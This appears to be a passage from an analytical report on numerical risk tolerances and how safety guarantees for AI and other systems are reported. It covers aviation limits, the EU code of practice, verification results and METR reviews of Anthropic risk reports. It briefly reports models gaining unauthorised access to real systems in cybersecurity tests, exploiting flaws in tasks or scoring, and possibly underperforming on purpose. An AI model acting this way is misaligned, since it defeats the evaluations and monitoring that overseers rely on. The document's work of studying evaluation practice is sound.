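Rudner's argument applies to an evaluator who declares that a model has passed. The verdict is a reason to release the model, so the pass mark reflects a view of how bad a mistaken release would be, even if the evaluator copied the mark from somebody else. For a general-purpose model, a single pass also covers users with very different stakes, which is the problem Jeffrey raised with his vaccine example.

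An evaluator who reports only that a model had no failures in 299 tests is closer to Jeffrey's ideal. The report still depends on value judgements about what counts as a failure and when to stop testing, and it doesn't give the kind of probability that Jeffrey wanted scientists to report. Jeffrey's division of labour also requires one party to report the evidence and another to accept it. A developer that tests its own model and then decides whether to release it does both.

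### Aviation's one in a billion

The best-known numerical target comes from aviation. In the United States, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour.

In aviation, the limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each potentially fatal failure condition is based on the accident record and a convention as well as on harm. Regulators started from the accident record, in which system failures caused about one serious accident per ten million flight hours, and decided that new designs should do no worse. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, a typical large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of the total. The figure of 100 is a convention that lets engineers check each condition separately.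 An aircraft with 200 such conditions, all at the limit, would have twice the target accident rate.

Copying aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours to another field can be badly misleading, because the limit makes sense only alongside the number of hours that aircraft fly. For a chatbot that handles about a billion requests a day, one catastrophic failure per billion requests would mean about one a day.

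Aviation rules also omit such a number where nobody can work out the probability. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), exempts certain emergency evacuation equipment from the general requirement on failure probabilities, because so many different events can lead to an evacuation. The FAA instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. A separate rule limits the severity of certain brake failures, so that a single failure can at most double the stopping distance on the ground.

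### Whether AI risks are too uncertain for numbers

The main objection to numerical targets for AI is that nobody can estimate the risks well enough to tell whether a system meets them. Experts disagree widely about the most severe risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

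Koessler and colleagues accept much of this objection. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the probability of an unlikely disaster is hard to estimate in any field. A numerical target may even make the estimates worse, because a company that wants to release a model has a reason to underestimate the risk. They suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps, such as acquiring a biological weapon and releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the final figure.

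They conclude that estimates of risk should inform decisions but not determine them. A company would first state how much risk is acceptable, then estimate which capabilities would create more risk than that, and use those as its thresholds. Daily decisions would then depend on test scores, which are more reliable than estimates of risk, but the thresholds would have a stated connection to harm. Most developers' thresholds lack this connection. According to Ziosi and colleagues, capability thresholds often neglect circumstances that affect the risk, such as who might misuse the model.

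Another reply is that a company that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk, whether or not it has named a number. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much they will accept.

Rough numbers can also be enough to reject a tolerance. In the chatbot example, a failure rate of 1% permits 365,000 serious harms a year. If the guess for h is a hundred times too high, the true figure is still 3,650, far above the budget of one. But the guess is too rough to show that a rate of 2.7 in 100 million is safe, because if it is a hundred times too low, that rate permits 100 serious harms a year.

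The objection is therefore much stronger for unprecedented catastrophes than for common harms, such as bad medical advice, where developers can collect data on failures and their consequences. For catastrophes, the FAA's approach to evacuation equipment may be a better model than its one-in-a-billion standard, because regulators can require specific safeguards without first agreeing on a probability.

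### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models, a company must normally define measurable tiers for each large-scale risk it identifies, based at least partly on the model's capabilities and including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. The company must explain how it uses these tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why this method ensures that the risk is acceptable.

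The decision must include a safety margin, which resembles a guard band but has to cover more than sampling error. It must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, weak elicitation, and safeguards that fail or are bypassed. A company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must also send the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, a detailed justification, including the conditions under which it would no longer hold.

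These provisions set no numerical limit on harm and no minimum margin. They require a company to base its argument on harm, but the company decides how much harm is acceptable. A company could meet the requirement for measurable tiers with a test score it chose itself, and the AI Office would then have to judge whether the argument for that score is good enough.

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Models released before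 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). It is still unclear how strictly the AI Office will judge a company's acceptance criteria.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues, much as Rudner does, that a safety claim depends on choices about what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. Companies don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing them. The taxonomy would make it easier to see when two companies had chosen different tolerances, but somebody would still have to judge whether either was strict enough.

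### Who bears the harm and who sets the number

One serious harm a year among a chatbot's billion users is an annual risk of one in a billion per user if everyone is equally exposed. But if the failures affect only 1,000 people with a rare illness, to whom the chatbot gives wrong advice about their medicine, each of them faces an annual risk of 1 in 1,000. If the harm is death, that is ten times the level that British nuclear regulators treat as unacceptable.

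For this reason many regulators set one limit for the risk to any individual and another for accidents that kill many people. Some also set stricter limits to protect vulnerable groups, as the US does for oil and gas facilities near places such as schools and hospitals. AI developers would need similar limits, but their task is harder because a model can harm people anywhere in the world, including people who never used it, get no benefit from it and had no chance to refuse the risk.

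At present, developers mostly choose the tolerance themselves, and few do so openly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against practices from other high-risk industries. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company that doesn't state its tolerance still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders can't easily examine that implicit tolerance.

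Developers have a conflict of interest in choosing a tolerance, because a strict one costs them money while most of the harm from a loose one falls on others. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives to set the limits. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) agrees and adds that regulators should set them through democratically legitimate processes. Until that happens, it recommends that developers state their tolerance explicitly and consult the public. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds.

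The EU's code requires companies to assign responsibility for risk internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process is adequate. Clear roles make it harder for everyone in a company to assume somebody else has checked, but the person who "owns" a risk in this sense is not the person who suffers the harm.

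The work of applying the harm budget formula could be divided. A public body could set H, along with a limit on the risk to any individual. The developer would report N, and an independent evaluator would test whether the failure rate is below the resulting p. Neither companies nor governments can estimate h well alone, because companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about malicious actors and society's weak points.

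## How to report a guarantee that has a tolerance

A public body can compare a test result with a limit on harm only if it knows what the tester measured. "Safe to within 1%" is too vague, because it fits both a car that stops a millimetre too close and one that stops five metres too close. A reader can check a report by trying to describe the worst system that would satisfy every statement in it. If they can't, the report has left something out.

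### What a reader needs to know

The necessary details depend on how the tester produced the guarantee:

| | Certificate | Solver result | Sampling bound | Threshold test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Property | Stable answer, or stable and correct | The formula, and whether it describes a failure or a design | What counts as a failure | The dangerous ability, and the tasks that stand in for it |
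| Cases covered | Which inputs, and what shape of perturbation set | Range of each unknown, and any excluded region | Source of the cases | Tasks, tools, attempts and budget |
| Tolerance | ε and the measure of distance | δ in the units of each equation | p per prompt, response or run | Pass mark, and the limit behind it |
| Side on which errors fall | A robust input may go uncertified | False alarms for a failure, real shortfalls for a design | Some failures allowed | Weak elicitation makes a model look safer |
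| Confidence | α for smoothing, none for a proof | None | 1 − α | Chance that a model at the limit passes |
| Main assumptions | How the deployed network rounds | Model of the machine | Independent cases, same source in use, accurate grading | The model does its best |
| No clear result | Timeouts and abstentions | δ-sat | Cases nobody could grade | Refusals and broken tasks |

For every kind, the report should also give the date on which somebody fixed the tolerance.

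The treatment of unclear results can decide which system looks better. The table shows three ways to count the images on which Ladner and colleagues' verifier ran out of time, for two CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 2/255:

| Timeouts | CNN-7 | Wide CNN-7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 66.04% | 60.28% |
| Left out of the total | 70.69% | 70.36% |
| Count as successes | 72.62% | 74.61% |

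Only the first row gives a sound lower limit. Leaving out the timeouts makes the networks look almost equal, and counting them as successes reverses their order. Samples have the same problem. If 5 of 299 tests give no usable result and the rest are clean, leaving out the five gives a 95% upper limit of 1.01% on the failure rate, while counting them as failures gives 3.5%. METR (2026) found a real case in May when it reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In a small survey on how its models were used, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative.

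Reports also need to state what the tester did not look at. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that turned out to contain a fourth incident. The count of three was therefore correct only for the transcripts searched. Anthropic then ran an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

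### Four claims rewritten

"Our image classifier is provably robust" gives no radius and no share of images. For the first network in the table above, a sound version would be:

> For 66.04% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the network's answer was correct and a verifier proved that changing each pixel value by up to 2/255 cannot alter it. For another 10.92%, the answer was correct but the verifier found such a change that alters it. The verifier ran out of time (1,000 seconds per image) on 6.58%. The network misclassified the other 16.46% without any change. The proofs assume exact arithmetic and do not cover rotations, larger changes or other images.

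"A solver verified the braking controller to within 0.01" doesn't say whether the solver searched for failures or designed the controller, and in the second case the slack could hide real shortfalls. For a search on a redesigned controller, a report could read:

> The solver searched for a speed between 0 and 10 m/s at which the car stops less than 0.02 m outside the minimum gap, and returned "unsat". In the model, the car therefore has at least 0.02 m to spare at all these speeds. The slack of δ = 0.01 m could have caused a false alarm but not a false proof. The model assumes a dry road and brakes at full strength. Nobody has independently checked the solver's arithmetic.

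If the solver had returned δ-sat, the report should call the result inconclusive.

"The filter is 99% safe" doesn't say what the 99% is a share of. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a filter that blocks nothing still treats 99.9% of requests correctly. A better statement counts only the harmful ones:

> The testers ran the filter on 628 harmful requests, drawn at random from those staff found in October's traffic, and it missed two. They chose the number of requests in advance, and two people graded every result. For harmful requests from the same source, the filter misses at most 1%, with 95% confidence. The test did not measure false alarms or cover people who adapt their requests to the filter.

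The last weak claim is "the model is below the dangerous level". Suppose the danger begins when a model can solve half of all tasks of some kind:

> The model solved 13 of 40 tasks, counting two refusals as solved. Before the test, the testers decided that the model would pass if it solved 14 or fewer. A model able to solve half of all such tasks would pass only 4% of the time. The model had one attempt per task and a budget of 10 million tokens, and doubling the budget did not raise its score. The result does not cover users with better tools or more attempts, and it assumes the model did not underperform on purpose.

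### Curves and turning points

A developer who reports a single tolerance can pick the most favourable one. LipNeXt beats AOL at a radius of 36/255 and loses to it at 108/255, so the choice of radius determines which looks better. A curve of certified accuracy against radius shows both results. For Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing, the curve takes no extra computation, because these methods already give each image its own radius. A branch-and-bound verifier has to run again for each radius, although a proof at one radius also covers all smaller ones.

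The curve has to describe a single model. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results at radii of 0.5 and 3.0 came from classifiers with different amounts of noise, so a curve through both would not describe either classifier. The first has 49% certified accuracy at 0.5 but can't certify anything beyond about 0.95. The second is right on only 44% of unaltered images, so it can't reach 49% at any radius.

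For a sampling bound, the tester only needs to report the counts. From 299 clean tests, a reader can calculate a limit of 0.77% at 90% confidence, 1% at 95%, or 2.3% at 99.9%.

Tests of ability need to show how performance changes with the token budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes simulated cyberattacks run by the UK AI Security Institute, where raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as performance at that budget, not as the limit of what the model can do.

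Reporting the smallest tolerance at which the verdict changes also helps. Two of the braking controllers fail the exact requirement, but one passes with a tolerance of a millimetre and the other needs five metres. The same calculation shows how much a disputed choice affects the verdict. In OpenAI's test of tacit laboratory knowledge, Astra got 38 questions right and withheld full answers to 16, so it reaches the threshold of 48 if at least 10 of those 16 count as correct. At its success rate on the other questions, it would have got about 14 of them right, so the verdict doesn't depend on OpenAI's cautious decision to count all 16 as correct.

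For a δ-complete solver, the turning point depends partly on how the solver splits the problem, so it is more informative to put a margin in the formula and report the largest margin for which the solver returns "unsat".

Some verdicts depend on a judgement about which results to count. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes people. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the first estimate was about 13 hours. It fell to about 6 hours after reviewers removed successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the task or its scoring. If a policy set a threshold at 10 hours, the verdict would depend on whether reviewers removed those successes.

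*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with different treatments of the human completion times. An error in those times as large as the typical spread between people would move a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 6 hours could mean anything from 2.6 to about 14 hours. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. A policy based on the doubling time would therefore be less sensitive to these choices than one based on a single model's time horizon, though ErnestScribbler notes that more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that the available data can't test.

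### Fixing the tolerance before the test

Suppose a tester sets a maximum passing score of 14 out of 40, then sees a score of 15 and accepts it as close enough. The tester is in effect using a maximum of 15, which nearly doubles the chance of passing a model at the 50% limit. A tester who would raise the maximum to fit any score would pass every model.

If a developer has good reason not to publish a pass mark before the test, it can instead publish a *cryptographic hash* of the document that contains the mark. A hash is a short string calculated from the document. Finding a different document with the same hash is practically impossible, so when the developer releases the document after the test, anyone can check that it hasn't changed. The document should contain a long random string, or outsiders could discover the mark by hashing every likely value. The developer also has to state which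 test the hash belongs to, or it could publish hashes for several marks and later reveal only the convenient one.

If a threshold has to change because it was badly designed, the report should state which version applied. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the latest changes near the beginning, including a change to its threshold for automated AI research. The version matters here because the verdict was close. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

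### A registry for privacy parameters

*Differential privacy* offers a precedent for publishing tolerances. It releases statistics about a group while hiding whether any particular person's data were included. The method adds random noise, and a privacy parameter, usually written ε, limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. This ε is unrelated to the radius of a perturbation ball. The probability can change by a factor of at most about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when it is 1, 148 when it is 5, and more than 3 million when it is 15. Two companies can therefore both truthfully advertise differential privacy even if one of them guarantees almost no privacy.

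The number also needs a unit. A film recommendation service might apply its parameter to each film a person watches or to the person's whole viewing history, which protects much more. Losses also add up, so a limit of 1 per day permits up to 365 in a year.

Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019), in *Differential Privacy in Practice*, interviewed 11 people at all seven organisations they knew to be using differential privacy in 2016. One organisation had an overall privacy budget of 0.1, which its interviewee called "an arbitrary choice", and another was considering 1, 2 or 4 over a year. Some had used simulations to find a value that kept the data useful, and some had started from an earlier system. One had worked backwards from the attacks it feared, the only approach that put privacy ahead of usefulness.

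Dwork and colleagues proposed a public "Epsilon Registry" in which organisations would have to disclose seven things about each dataset:

- how information about one person could reach others
- what unit of data the parameter protects
- the parameter for each unit
- how fast the loss accumulates
- the total loss at which the organisation stops using the data
- the variant of differential privacy
- the reasons for all these choices

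They doubted that companies would do this voluntarily. Companies may think that secrecy makes attacks harder, that customers won't understand the details, or that a precise public statement could expose them to lawsuits. They therefore argued for a disclosure law. Four years after the proposal, many organisations still gave the parameter only in technical documents and left its implications out of their public statements.

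A registry makes comparisons easier, but equal numbers don't always mean equal protection. According to Dwork and colleagues, small values of the parameter all mean much the same thing, but the effect of a large value depends on the system. With a large enough value, one system might publish everybody's dental habits almost openly, while another with the same value reveals only a fairly accurate total. Comparisons would be harder in a registry for AI, because an image radius and a failure rate aren't measured on the same scale. The registry could still list the unit and the reason for each tolerance.

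### What NIST and OpenAI recommend

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two relevant documents in early 2026. The first, a draft called AI 800-2, describes voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models, from choosing a benchmark to reporting results. NIST announced the draft in January in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March.

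The second document, AI 800-3, covers the statistics. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its *generalized accuracy* on the wider set of questions they represent. Executive Gov, a trade publication, reports that the two can differ and need different calculations. For example, if a model always gives the same answers and gets 80 of 100 questions right, its accuracy on the benchmark is 80%, with no uncertainty. If those questions are a random sample of a larger set, the 95% interval for its accuracy on that set runs from about 71% to 87%. If a report gives only "80%", readers can't tell which accuracy that is.

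NIST recommends a type of statistical model that accounts for differences in difficulty between questions. In tests on 22 language models and three benchmarks, NIST found that this statistical model measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods. But it has to fit the data, so a report should also state the statistical model's assumptions.

OpenAI's guidance, from May, is about outside evaluations of advanced models. It asks evaluators to disclose:

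- the claim that the test should support
- what the tasks involve
- the exact system, including its tools and safeguards
- the budget, including the number of attempts
- how they drew out the model's best performance
- how they checked for problems such as cheating, refusals and deliberate underperformance

The first item matters because different claims need different tests. To compare two models, an evaluator should test them under the same conditions. To find out what one model can do, the evaluator should use the best tools available, even if no other model has had them. The budget matters because a low success rate may not stop an attacker. If an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 2% of the time, a success costs about $500 on average. OpenAI suggests reporting this figure where testers can measure it.

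The list doesn't include sampling error or when the tester set the pass mark. A tester could follow the list completely and still report a pass on 40 tasks, using a pass mark chosen after the test. OpenAI also doesn't settle how outside evaluators should test for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

### A low rating with inadequate evidence

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "low". The previous report had rated it "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the rating was right, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently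 ruling out misalignment".

These two judgements are compatible because the first is about the risk and the second is about how much Anthropic's evidence helps to estimate it. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Suppose the methods would rate a model "low" 95% of the time if its risk were low, and 80% of the time if it were high. A "low" rating would then multiply the odds that the risk is low by only about 1.2. A report that rates a risk should therefore estimate how often its methods would miss a higher one, for example by testing them on models that researchers have deliberately made unsafe.

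The reason for a rating matters too. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of their training or the safeguards around them. A rating based mainly on limited abilities needs a new assessment whenever the models improve.

METR's May review had come to a similar conclusion about automated research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It drew on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. In both cases, a reader who saw only "METR agrees" would have overestimated the evidence in Anthropic's reports.

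A review needs the same disclosures as the report it assesses. Jurkovic and colleagues state that their review was fairly lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing. METR saw examples that the public version omits, and they made it think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version were therefore likely to form too favourable a view.

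### Secrecy, gaming and length

Full disclosure can give away commercial secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a serious reason if faster development is dangerous, but removing the evidence leaves outsiders unable to check the conclusion.

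Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. She writes that companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, and that outside scientists have less to gain than company staff from moving fast. Publication also makes it easier to spot evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to the company. She thinks companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable and says METR withheld its own prompts and code from a recent report.

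When evidence has to stay secret, the report can still say whether it was important to the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. In the October assessment, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement about the missing evidence, but they know where they are relying on it.

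Disclosure can also help people game a test. A developer can train a model on published questions, and an attacker can reuse published examples of a filter's failures. Publishing the tolerance itself is usually less risky. A robustness certificate holds even if the attacker knows the radius, and a sampling bound doesn't depend on keeping p secret. A tester can therefore publish the number of failures, the source of the cases and the limit, and keep the questions and failing prompts private. Publishing the limit is riskier when a check catches cheating only above it. In the simulated attacks on TAO, for example, dishonest providers kept every change just within the permitted rounding error. If the limit is loose, the remedy is to tighten it rather than hide it, since an attacker may be able to find a secret limit by trial and error.

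A complete report can also be too long for most people to read. Anthropic's August report has 186 pages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, picks out several disclosures from its later sections that a reader of the summary could easily miss, including a case in which agents worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Technical detail may also fail to persuade the people who need it. Several of the engineers whom Dwork and colleagues interviewed found that theorems did little to convince their coworkers, while simulations with adjustable settings worked well. A long report could open with a statement of about 100 words for each guarantee, like the four above, with one example of the worst failure that the tolerance permits.
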